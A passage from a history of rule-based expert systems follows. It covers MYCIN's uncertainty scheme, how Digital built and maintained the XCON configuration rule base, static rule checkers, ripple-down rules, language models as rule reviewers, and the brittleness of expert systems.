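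The MYCIN team accepted much of the criticism. In January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, Edward Shortliffe had written a memo that made several of the same points and described five alternative schemes. He thought one that used prior probabilities deserved serious consideration. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already performing well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule, even if a sounder method would need two or more. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether they were modeling how physicians think or how they ought to think, they said they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions and that physicians could understand. Adams, too, attributed MYCIN's performance to its short chains of reasoning, and warned that the scheme would do worse in many other fields.

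Heckerman later compared methods in Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Its first version was rule-based, he recalls in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988), he ran 24 usable cases through a simple form of Bayes' theorem and a close relative of MYCIN's combination formula, using the same expert's probabilities for both. Each method chose the best diagnosis, judged from the expert's own assessment, in 17 cases. The expert rated the probabilities from Bayes' theorem as more accurate, although the statistical evidence for that difference was modest. In this test, the approximation picked diagnoses as well as the theorem did, much as the MYCIN team had argued.

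Shortliffe nevertheless came to favor Bayesian networks, which he and Heckerman recommend in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* as a promising practical basis for expert systems. But the networks give up some of the independence that made rules attractive. If Holmes learns that passing trucks can also set off his alarm, he has to revise the alarm's table and expand it from four entries to eight, instead of just adding a rule about trucks.

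## XCON: building and maintaining a large rule base

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose most of the parts in a computer, so few of the machines it sold were alike. A typical VAX-11/780 order had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. Employees called technical editors checked orders for missing or incompatible parts and told the assembly technicians where everything went. In *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 article about working at Digital, Polit recalls that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

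R1, the program that finally did the job, didn't need anything like MYCIN's certainty factors, because a circuit board either fits a slot or doesn't. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, observes that configuration programs rarely need to reason about uncertainty. R1 did need many exact constraints, and Digital's staff, who called the program XCON, were still adding and changing them years later.

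### From 250 rules to 750

John McDermott and Michael Rychener of Carnegie Mellon visited Digital in December 1978. The manager responsible for the configuration problem wanted to believe in their approach but was not convinced enough to fund it, so they offered to build a small prototype first. Dick Caruso, an engineer at Digital, had already divided the task into subtasks, and he gave McDermott two configuration manuals. About three person-months of work produced a program with 250 rules that could configure simple orders. About 60 people watched a demonstration in April 1979, and Digital agreed to support further work.

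McDermott later thought they had been lucky in their choice of machine. They had nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. If they had, he believed, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

After the demonstration, McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. He estimated that the rest would take four or five more months, and this became a commitment to configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then R1 had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. Someone also had to describe all 420 components that Digital supported for the machine. This took another three person-months, because no single source at Digital listed the eight or so properties that R1 needed for each one.

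McDermott got most of the new rules by showing R1's configurations to people who did the job. When asked to describe their work, these experts could reliably list the subtasks and their order. They brought up the exceptions when they saw R1 make a mistake. McDermott would find the rule responsible, ask what was wrong with its conditions, and either correct it or split it into two rules for situations that R1 had treated as the same. The discussion usually reminded the expert of related cases, so one mistake could lead to several rules.

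*R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives an example of where so many exceptions came from. Circuit boards plug into *backplanes*, which are rows of slots inside a box. The basic task, which might be all a simple customer order requires, is to sort the boards by priority and speed, then put each one into a backplane of the right type. But a nine-slot backplane can replace two four-slot ones only in some positions, because the second and third four-slot positions draw power from different regulators. A full-width board does not fit in the first or last slot. A board that connects terminals also needs space for a panel in the same cabinet. If there is no space, the configurer must either change the sequence of boards or move all the remaining boards to other cabinets.

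McDermott concluded that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. That ratio is rough, because it comes from counting rules, and some of the 500 new rules covered types of components that the prototype had never handled. In a short conference paper also titled *R1*, McDermott counted only the rules about configuration itself, with fewer than 200 in the prototype and 480 in the later version. By that count, the added knowledge was between about 1.4 and 2 times the original. On either count, the prototype was further from complete than its success with simple orders had suggested.

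### Fifty test orders, then the factory

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results ten orders at a time. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults and ran the affected orders again.

The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that human configurers did not work out. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became R1's supervisor and checked its diagrams before technicians built anything from them.

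From May 1980, supervisors filled out a form whenever they believed R1 had configured an order incorrectly. By the end of the year they had filled one out for about 40% of orders. This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected R1 to get at least 90% right soon after the test.

An engineer investigated each report and found five causes, which occurred about equally often. If each order had at most one report, the shares are roughly as follows.

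| Cause of the report | Share of all orders |
|---|---|
| Wrong description of a component | 8% |
| Wrong rule | 8% |
| Missing rule | 8% |
| Error in the order as someone had entered it | 8% |
| No fault; the person reporting was mistaken | 8% |

Faulty or missing rules therefore affected about 16% of orders. In the test, the figure would have been 24% if each of the 12 mistakes had spoiled a different order. The comparison is loose, since one bad rule could have spoiled several test orders, and factory supervisors may have missed faults that an expert would have found in an hour. Still, it doesn't suggest that R1's rules did worse in the factory than in the test. The test looked better because people remembered that R1 eventually configured all 50 orders correctly, after McDermott corrected the rules that had failed.

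Those corrections were a poor guide to whether R1 would configure the next order correctly. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer". Its work also got harder during the year, as it spread to all of Digital's final assembly plants in the United States and, in October, began to configure a second machine, the VAX-11/750. The people who were supposed to correct its rules were still learning how to do so.

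R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which had been one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that his plant never did this. It assembled what it could from the parts on the order while someone asked the customer about the rest. Technicians could not build from R1's diagrams because they included parts the plant did not have permission to add. This complaint led Digital to request a second pass over incomplete orders. The experts in the test had judged whether the configurations were correct, which would not have revealed this problem.

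McDermott worried that Digital's managers still thought of R1 as an ordinary program that would one day be free of bugs. He compared R1 to a human expert, who never finishes learning and occasionally makes mistakes. He wasn't sure that any large corporation was emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

### A shorter rule base, and then a longer one

While Digital was working out how to use R1, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote it in OPS5. They could have translated the old rules from OPS4, the previous version of the language, in a few weeks. Instead they spent about four person-months reorganizing the rules, because McDermott had added so many things he had not planned for.

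| Change | Rules |
|---|---|
| First version | about 750 |
| Removed: tests of whether R1 had finished a subtask | −100 |
| Removed: extra look-ups of component data | −50 |
| Removed: redundant or needlessly specific rules and clumsy strategies | −150 |
| Added: replacements for two Lisp procedures | +25 |
| Added: new capabilities | +25 |
| Rewritten version | about 500 |

The tests in the second row turned out to be unnecessary because R1 nearly always had enough information to choose a correct next step, so it rarely had to undo anything. McDermott had expected it to try out partial configurations and reject the bad ones. A subtask was finished when no more of its rules applied.

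McDermott had written two subtasks as fixed Lisp procedures because the experts had sworn that they had told him everything relevant to them. The experts turned out to be wrong, and in the new version he used rules, which were easier to extend.

About a fifth of the first version was redundant or clumsy, even though one person had written most of it in less than a year. McDermott thought this was hard to avoid because the experts could supply their knowledge only a little at a time, and a rule base that grows that way becomes convoluted. A rewrite could make the rule base much easier to read once most of the knowledge was available, and he expected R1 to need more than one.

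In the half-year after the rewrite, the rule base grew again, adding 350 rules to reach about 850 by December 1980. Only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The rest gave R1 more to do. About 50 provided the second pass over incomplete orders, about 100 handled special instructions for customers who were buying many nearly identical machines, and about 100 determined where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room.

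The figures for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that relies on a 1984 paper by Judith Bachant and McDermott. The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | What the program could configure |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Simple VAX-11/780 orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | More complex VAX-11/780 orders |
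| Mid-1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | The same machine |
| December 1980 | about 850 | VAX-11/780 and VAX-11/750 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Two further models, one of them a PDP-11 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Every Digital system that sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | A product line with about 20,000 parts |

Polit gives 2,500 rules, which fits this sequence because his article is an edited version of a talk from 1983.

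### The people who kept it running

McDermott estimated that R1 took a little less than one person-year of work before it could begin to replace human experts. To run it, Digital planned a group of 12 people. Besides the manager, Arnold Kraft, three collected component data, five maintained and extended the program, and three worked on how orders and problem reports moved between departments. At full strength, the group put in about twelve times the labor of McDermott's original project every year.

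Most of the group had no background in AI, and some of those maintaining the rules had hardly programmed before. McDermott found that they needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5. Polit reported that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over maintenance. The accounts are compatible, since learning OPS5 takes less time than learning a thousand rules that someone else wrote in it.

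Carnegie Mellon also designed XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components and passed the resulting order to XCON. Digital had to train a second group to maintain it because XCON's maintainers had no time to spare. The company then set up a formal training program, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, though he gave no budget figures.

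### Two causes of the maintenance cost

According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. This was partly because Digital kept changing what it sold. Every new processor, disk drive or cabinet could bring new constraints, which a program written without rules would also have needed to reflect.

Keeping component descriptions in a database reduced the work of maintaining the rules. Between 1979 and the late 1980s, the number of parts grew nearly fiftyfold, from 420 to about 20,000, while the number of rules grew about eightfold. A rule that selected a power supply of the right voltage still worked when Digital added another power supply to the catalog. Staff needed to change the rules only if a new part behaved in ways the existing rules did not cover.

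Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON became harder to change. The difficulty came from how its rules affected one another, not from changes to the products.

R1 controlled its subtasks with facts that McDermott called *contexts*, which were much like the phases in the computer shop. Of the 480 rules he had extracted from experts, 96 were there to detect when to start a subtask. Each subtask had one rule that ended it, and this rule had to run last.

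McDermott achieved this by giving the closing rule no conditions except those on the context. If the facts in one activation include all the facts in another and at least one more, OPS4 runs the larger one first. The closing rule therefore had to wait until no other rule in its subtask could run. The same policy put exceptions ahead of ordinary cases, as in this invented example:

```
Ordinary rule   IF    the current subtask is assigning power supplies
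                AND   a cabinet needs a power supply
                THEN  give the cabinet a standard supply

Special rule    IF    the current subtask is assigning power supplies
                AND   a cabinet needs a power supply
                AND   a module in that cabinet draws a heavy current
                THEN  give the cabinet a large supply
```

Each condition matches one fact. The special rule matches both of the ordinary rule's facts and a third, so it runs first. The cabinet then no longer needs a supply, so the ordinary rule no longer applies to it.

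Now suppose Digital starts selling to sites with a different voltage. A maintainer adds the condition "the customer's site uses 120 volts" to the ordinary rule. Each rule now matches a fact that the other does not, so OPS4 can no longer treat one as a special case of the other and has to choose between them by some other policy, such as which facts are newer. A cabinet with a heavy load may then get the standard supply, even though the special rule hasn't changed. Neither rule refers to the other, so the maintainer would have to know about the special rule already or find the fault by running an order that triggers it.

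McDermott could remember most of these relationships when XCON had a few hundred rules, but nobody could once it had thousands and a staff of newcomers. Neumann reports that XCON's developers found it harder and harder to make rules run in the proper order, partly because their predecessors had used tricks to force the order they wanted. Some rules also served more than one situation, so anyone who changed a rule could not be sure of its original purpose.

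In 1981 McDermott cited R1, with good reason, as evidence that rule-based programs are easy to extend. For example, the rules for customers' special instructions required almost no changes to the existing rules. They took effect at a suitable point in the normal process, changed some facts to suit the customer, and let the process continue. But anyone who later changed the normal process would need to know that these rules might interrupt it, so the ease of adding rules did not make the whole program easier to understand.

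### Making the order explicit with RIME

Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Neumann describes three main features. First, a developer assigns each rule to a *problem space*, which corresponds to a subtask, so the division into subtasks becomes part of the language. Second, a developer can state a method for each problem space. Third, templates define the permitted kinds of rule, so developers don't each invent their own way to write the same thing.

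In simplified form, one common method has four steps:

1. Propose the possible actions.
2. Eliminate the unsuitable ones.
3. Apply an action that remains.
4. Evaluate the result, then either repeat the steps or leave the subtask.

In the power supply example, this method could use three rules. One would propose the standard supply, another would propose the large one, and a third would eliminate the standard supply for any cabinet with a heavy load. The program would apply a choice only after the elimination step, regardless of how many facts each rule matched. If a maintainer then added the voltage condition to the rule proposing the standard supply, the third rule would still eliminate that supply for heavily loaded cabinets. A developer would also know to check the elimination rules to find out why a cabinet had not received a standard supply.

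RIME could not reduce the number of new products, so it addressed only the second cause of the maintenance work. If a new disk drive needed an unusual cable, a developer would still have to find that out and record it correctly.

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME in 1987, while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could judge whether it might be easier to maintain, but not how well it handled several years of product changes. A direct test would have had developers of similar experience make the same changes in the old and new versions, then compared the time they took and the faults they introduced. Early results deserve caution because R1 had also seemed easy to extend soon after McDermott rewrote it.

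Neumann went further and argued that configuration needs an overall sequence, which OPS5 was poorly suited to express. XCON's rules mixed facts about valid configurations with instructions about what to do next. He preferred to describe the valid configurations separately, as a hierarchy of parts, and to use rules only where they fitted. His example was SICONFEX, which Siemens developed in 1985 to configure the operating system of its process-control computers, and which combined rules with several other ways of representing knowledge. Neumann was helping to build a tool based on this approach, so he had a stake in the argument, and by 1988 SICONFEX had been through fewer years of change than XCON. But his diagnosis agrees with Digital's, because RIME also separated the sequence of work from the knowledge about parts.

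### Accuracy, savings and XCON's later years

The best evidence of accuracy is still the problem reports from 1980. The people closest to XCON described its later performance only in general terms. Polit called it "far superior" to the version Digital had received in 1980, and Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, puts XCON's accuracy at 95–98% and says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. The notes cite no source for these figures and do not define an accurate configuration. A rate that high is plausible after six years of corrections, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts errors in the component data or in the orders.

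The usual figure for XCON's savings, $25 million a year, appears in the Middlesex notes and in Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, but neither explains how it was calculated. Time's description of the program is also slightly inaccurate. It says XCON helped salespeople choose parts, which was XSEL's job, and dates its first use to 1981, a year later than McDermott does. Neither McDermott nor Polit put a figure on the savings. Digital clearly thought the program worth its cost, since it kept paying people to maintain it and then paid for a new version. It is unknown whether the $25 million was the saving before or after those costs.

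Barker and O'Connor, both on Digital's staff, looked back on ten years of this work in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989), published in *Communications of the ACM*. They described a group of configuration systems that had grown up around XCON. Dennis O'Connor had been R1's main sponsor in the company since the first demonstration. XCON's end is much less well documented than its beginning, and it is unclear when Digital stopped using it. Compaq bought Digital in 1998.

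## Methods for keeping a rule base correct

In 1980 Digital's staff learned about faulty rules in R1 from supervisors' reports, after the program had configured an order wrongly. A *static check* can find some faults earlier because it analyzes the rules without running any cases. Another program can read and compare the rules because they share a uniform format. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece dates what most people regard as the first such tool to 1982, when a Stanford group wrote a rule checker for ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program.

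### Six kinds of fault

Suppose a computer shop uses rules to choose a carrier for each order. Its order form records whether the customer is a business or a private buyer, and whether the parcel is light or heavy.

| Rule | If | Then | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | business, light | courier | *Subsumed*: rule 3 gives the same result with fewer conditions |
| 2 | light, business | courier | *Redundant*: it repeats rule 1 |
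| 3 | business | courier | |
| 4 | business, heavy | truck | *Conflicting*: rule 3 picks a courier for the same order |
| 5 | private, light | post | |
| none | private, heavy | ? | *Missing*: no rule covers these orders |
| 6 | insured | signature needed | *Circular*: rule 7 leads back to its condition |
| 7 | signature needed | insured | *Circular*: rule 6 leads back to its condition |
| 8 | reseller | truck | *Unreachable*: the form has no such customer type |

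The harm from each fault depends on the engine. Rule 2 causes no errors until someone changes the carrier in rule 1 and forgets to change the copy. In a program with certainty factors it would do harm immediately, because two copies of a rule with a factor of 0.4 would combine to give 0.64. Rules 6 and 7 are harmless in CLIPS, which normally ignores duplicate facts. A backward-chaining engine could loop through them forever unless it kept track of the goals it was already trying to prove.

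In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe considered only conflict, among the first three faults, a certain error. An expert might, for example, write a subsumed rule on purpose so that a more specific finding adds a little weight to a conclusion.

### How the ONCOCIN checker worked

ONCOCIN advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programs. Each of its rules set one value, such as the dose of a drug, and named the treatments it applied to. Every fact was certain, so the rules needed no certainty factors.

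The checker first grouped the rules that set the same value for the same treatment. It then listed every condition those rules used and made a table with a row for each combination of values. Finally, it marked which rules applied in each row and what they concluded.

One of these tables covered the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a combination called CVP, after a developer had added one rule and deleted another. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation, which made eight combinations. The checker found two rules that gave the same dose for one combination, two that gave different doses for another, and two combinations with no rule at all. It could propose a missing rule in English, leaving the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

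Two other rules also gave different doses for the same patients, but the checker did not report a conflict because the developers had labeled one of them as a default. ONCOCIN tried that rule only after all the ordinary rules had failed. The label allowed the checker to distinguish an intended exception from a mistake.

The group ran the checker regularly while building the rule base. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, usually because someone had named the wrong treatment in a rule, which put the rule in the wrong table. Once, it proposed a rule for a combination of facts that made no sense. When the developers discussed why, they realized that several of their yes-or-no facts were really alternative values of a single fact. Suwa and colleagues show that the checker was useful, but they give no counts of the faults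 it caught or missed.

This method produces large tables when many conditions matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 rows, some of which may describe impossible cases, such as a pregnant man. An expert has to review the proposed rules and reject the meaningless ones.

### Faults that run through several rules

Comparing rules within one table cannot reveal a circular chain, because the rules in the chain set different values. CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, looked for such chains, unreachable conclusions, illegal values and dead-end conditions, and charted which rules depended on which. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) report that they used it on a wide variety of rule bases and found that it could catch many programming errors before testing began.

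Conflicts can also span several rules. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, worked out which combinations of input facts led to each conclusion. In an example from Preece, one rule classifies every teaching assistant as staff, and another classifies every enrolled teaching assistant as a student. If the university does not allow anyone to be both, the rules produce an impossible result for an enrolled teaching assistant. A program that has listed the conditions for each conclusion can find this conflict, because the conditions for "staff" are a subset of those for "student".

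However, neither rule includes the requirement that staff and students be different people. A person has to declare that, and the checker can find only contradictions that follow from such declarations or from logic alone.

KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 combinations of facts. In the worst case, the number of combinations triples with each input, since a combination can include the fact, include its opposite or leave it out. With 25 inputs, there would be about 850 billion. Ginsberg argued that the worst case would rarely occur, because it would take a rule base larger than anyone had written by hand. Boeing later used a version of the tool on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults. None of the seven came close to the worst case, but the checks still took a lot of computation.

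Preece worked on another checker, COVER, which found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. The simplest checks, which compared each rule with a list of the values that every fact could take, found the largest share of these faults. A check of this kind would find rule 8 in the shop's table. These checks also took the least computation, which grew only in proportion to the number of rules.

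### False alarms and wrong policies

Some of the suspicious patterns that a static check reports are harmless. The tools that Preece reviewed mostly treated rules as logical statements and ignored the order in which an engine would run them. Such a checker would report a conflict between XCON's ordinary rule for power supplies and its special rule for heavy loads, even though the developers relied on the special rule running first. It would have a similar problem with the two CLIPS rules that competed for a spare graphics card. Researchers had some success proving facts about execution order, but mostly for toy programs such as a tic-tac-toe player.

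A more serious limit is that a rule base can pass every check and still give the wrong advice. Suppose the shop removes the faulty rules and adds one that sends heavy private orders by truck. Its carrier table is now consistent and complete:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Business | courier | truck |
| Private | post | truck |

If the owner wanted business parcels to go by post and private ones by courier, but the programmer wrote down the reverse, the checker would give the same result, because it has no information about what the owner wants.

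A correct rule can also become wrong without anyone editing it. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, studied how British Coal handled employees' claims for work injuries. Its clerks had to take in as many as 100 changes a year, including up to 25 relevant court judgments, 20 new regulations and 15 decisions on company policy, as well as changes in medical opinion.

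Their example of a rule that hides its origins concerns an old British pension. The law gave it to people who were over pensionable age on July 5, 1948, and a separate section set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert might write a rule allowing claims from men born before July 5, 1883 and women born before July 5, 1888. This gives the right answer, but if Parliament changed the section on pensionable age, a maintainer could not tell from the rule that it depended on that section.

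Bench-Capon and Coenen recommended writing rules that matched the structure of the law, so that when a section changed, maintainers could find the corresponding part of the rule base. Critics objected that a useful system also needs expertise in interpreting vague terms, and that including it would break the match. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that offices like British Coal's had already written this expertise down as guidance for clerks, and that developers could represent the guidance separately, with rules that matched its structure.

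Finding a wrong policy requires comparing the program's answers with answers known to be right. EMYCIN could store an expert's corrected conclusions for a case and compare them with the results of a later run. But Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of test cases could rarely guarantee that a rule base was free of errors.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney made this comparison with past cases part of correcting a rule. They had maintained GARVAN-ES1, a program in routine use from the mid-1980s that wrote comments for physicians on thyroid hormone tests. Experts accepted about 96% of its comments at the start. Four years of corrections raised this to 99.7% but roughly doubled the size of the rule base. Each correction took care because a change that fixed one patient's report could spoil other reports that the program had been getting right.

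*Ripple-down rules* are an alternative to editing existing rules. When a rule gives a wrong answer, an expert attaches the correction to it as an exception, and the program stores the case that prompted the correction.

Suppose the shop starts again with a rule that a clerk wrote for order 12 to send heavy parcels by truck. Later the program chooses a truck for order 85, which is going to an island. The clerk says the order should go by ferry, and the program shows how the two orders compare.

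| | Order 12 | Order 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | heavy | heavy |
| Customer | business | private |
| Destination | mainland | island |
| Correct carrier | truck | ferry |

The clerk must choose at least one difference as the reason for the new answer, and picks the destination. The program then adds rule B beneath rule A:

```
Rule A   IF      the parcel is heavy
         THEN    send it by truck              (from order 12)
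         EXCEPT
            Rule B   IF    the destination is an island
                     THEN  send it by ferry    (from order 85)
```

The engine checks rule B only if rule A applies, so the correction cannot affect light parcels. Order 12 still goes by truck because it does not meet the new condition. If rule B later gives a wrong result, the clerk can attach an exception to it in the same way. If no rule applies to an order, the clerk adds one that the engine tries only when none of the existing rules applies.

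The clerk can still pick the wrong difference. "The customer is private" also separates the two orders, but it would send every heavy private order by ferry, including those to the mainland. The stored case protects only order 12, not the other orders that rule A handled correctly. The structure can also require repetition. If light parcels to islands need the ferry too, the clerk has to add the exception again under another rule.

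PEIRS, the successor to GARVAN-ES1, used ripple-down rules to comment on a wider range of pathology tests at a Sydney hospital in the early 1990s. Pathologists corrected it themselves during their normal work, usually taking a few minutes per rule, and it grew from about 200 rules to more than 2,000 in around four years. This is good evidence that experts could maintain a large rule base without a programmer, but weaker evidence that ripple-down rules were more accurate, because PEIRS covered different tests from GARVAN-ES1 and nobody compared the two methods on the same work.

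### Tracing the effects of a change: the Hubble system

Most rule bases have no such structure to confine a correction. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes one written in OPS5. The program, Transformation, turned an astronomer's description of planned observations into the detailed parameters that scheduling software needed. It went into operation in December 1985, before the telescope was launched. The main developer of its rules maintained them for eight months, then handed them over to a colleague with limited experience of the project.

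The developers kept the rules for each goal in one file. A maintainer adding a rule about merging two exposures could therefore find examples to copy, and could often trace a fault to one file. But the files did not show what else the new rule might affect. Lindenmayer and colleagues called this a "formidable problem" for a programmer who did not know the structure of the rule base well.

One proposed method would map the connections between rules automatically. Two rules are connected if one can create or remove a fact that matches a condition of the other. In Transformation, for example, one rule created a fact saying that two parallel exposures might merge, and another deleted such facts if the first exposure was for acquiring the telescope's target. Any other rule that used these facts could lose its activations when the deleting rule ran, so the map would list such rules for review whenever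 someone added or changed a deletion.

The same method would have helped with XCON's rules for power supplies. The ordinary rule and the special rule both use up the fact that a cabinet needs a supply, so a maintainer who edited one would have seen the other on the list.

Lindenmayer and colleagues also suggested measuring how tangled a rule base is by dividing the number of connections by the square of the number of rules. A program with 100 rules and 300 connections would score 3%, while one in which any rule could affect any other would score 100%. The map covers all possible data, so some of the rules it lists for a change may be unaffected in practice. It shows only direct effects, and a maintainer would have to follow further connections to find the rest.

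In 1987 they had not yet built the tool, and they gave no figures for repair times or errors, so their account is better evidence that rules were hard to change than that the tool would help. It does show that the difficulty was not limited to systems like XCON, with thousands of rules and frequent new products, since it arose here when one person took over from another within a year.

### Language models as reviewers

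A language model can read a rule base and comment on it without anyone defining the faults in advance. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) compared such reviews with static checks. They fixed the design and criteria before the runs and planted one known fault in each item. The static checks worked on executable rules, while the models reviewed rules, program code and prompts.

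Static checks found every planted structural fault at every size without calling a model. The models almost always found contradictory rules and references to unknown facts, but they did much worse at finding unreachable and missing rules as the items grew. At 64 rules, models reading code or prompts found the unreachable rule in only two or three of ten items. Models reviewing the rules themselves found the missing rule in three of ten, and those reviewing code or prompts never found it.

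This is likely because a contradiction is visible in two statements, while finding a missing rule means working through the combinations the other rules leave uncovered. A static checker checks every combination, so its perfect score on faults with exact definitions is not surprising. The comparison was also small. Each item had one fault, whereas a neglected rule base may have dozens that hide one another, and most of the group's measurements used artificial tasks and one family of models.

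Models might still help with faults that static checks cannot define. In a separate pilot by Handschuh and colleagues, a model reviewed short policy changes, each containing one decision that contradicted the stated reason for the change. The model found the contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews. The researchers warned that these cases were easy and recommended keeping static checks and adding a model.

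Static checks also help with rules that language models write. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Without static checks, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 for a retailer could never work, and one of the retailer's rules would have blocked every conversation. With the checks on, all the remaining rules could work, but a rule that can work may still be wrong. When the researchers switched off one check, the system produced a working rule about eligibility for compensation that also controlled flight bookings.

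Models are not always reliable at finding contradictions either. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested two models on a set of twelve written rules for generating code. The researchers wrote a new rule to oppose each existing one and asked the models which rules it conflicted with. Of the eleven opposing pairs that affected the test tasks, one model found nine and the other found five.

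Both models also missed a less obvious conflict in all five attempts. One rule required a program to preserve the type of its input, and another, which shared no words with the first, specified how to treat invalid input. Rerunning a saved input exposed the conflict immediately, because a program that had previously returned 29.75 now stopped with an error.

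## Failures outside the rules, and why systems were abandoned

The computer shop's carrier table can be consistent, complete and exactly what the owner wants, and the program can still book the wrong carrier. Suppose an order contains a large battery that couriers refuse to handle. The order form has no field for batteries, so no rule can test for them. A static check of every combination of values on the form finds nothing missing, and the program books a courier.

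In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, who had helped found AI research in the 1950s, called expert systems "brittle" because of this kind of weakness. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually could not recognize their own limits.

### Three kinds of brittleness

The mildest failure occurs when no rule applies. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the bacterium that causes it only after the Stanford group had finished MYCIN. When a physician entered a bacterium that was not in the program, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the physician can see that the program has no advice. A physician who did not suspect the new organism would get no warning, because MYCIN would select from the organisms in its rules.

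A second failure occurs when a rule's conditions are met but an unstated assumption behind it is false. Clancey discusses a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule's only condition is the patient's age. It therefore depends on the assumption that protecting the teeth always matters more than any benefit the drug could have for the child. That assumption is sensible when another antibiotic would work. If a child had a fatal infection that only tetracycline could cure, a physician would accept the damage, but the rule would still forbid the drug.

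The third failure occurs when a case lies outside the program's field and the program does not detect this. McCarthy's example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhea, the patient would most likely die long before then. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no way to represent illness or death, so nobody could have written a rule comparing how fast the drug works with how fast the disease kills.

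This last failure is the most dangerous because the bad advice looks just like good advice. It also happened outside medicine. In a comment on *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections of the 1980s, an engineer said that rule-based programs from the mid-1990s for diagnosing computer network faults gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules. The engineer worked for a competitor, but the description matches McCarthy's.

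The harm from brittleness depends on who uses the program. McCarthy asked medical experts whether someone could sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with their own microcomputers. Some approved, provided the doctors could keep its knowledge up to date. Others said it was not even close to usable, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy was unsure. He suspected that programmers underestimate their users, and a physician would presumably know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhea. Advice that left this out would be far more dangerous for someone with no medical training.

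Bobrow and colleagues thought builders should define the conditions under which a program's knowledge stops applying, but observed that rule bases often left these out. Builders could instead give the program a model of how things work. Sophie, a research program, could diagnose a faulty device by working out how the device should behave and comparing that with its actual output. But reasoning from first principles took so many small steps that such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems. MYCIN was faster partly because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms.

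### What GUIDON could not teach

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to teach from them. The Stanford group had hoped that rules good enough for advising physicians would also work for teaching medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show a student the rule that links steroids to *E. coli* in bacterial meningitis, but it could not explain why steroids matter. MYCIN's answers to WHY referred only to its rules and goals.

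Clancey worked out what a good teacher would add to the steroid rule:

| Kind of knowledge | Content for the steroid rule |
|---|---|
| Strategy | When deciding which causes to consider, look for factors that broaden the list |
| Structure | In bacterial meningitis, a patient with weakened defenses may have an unusual organism |
| Rule | Steroids are evidence for *E. coli* and similar bacteria |
| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

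MYCIN stated only the third row explicitly. Some of the strategy was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. The steroid rule, for example, checked that the infection was meningitis before checking that it was bacterial. Its author had chosen that order, but the program did not record why.

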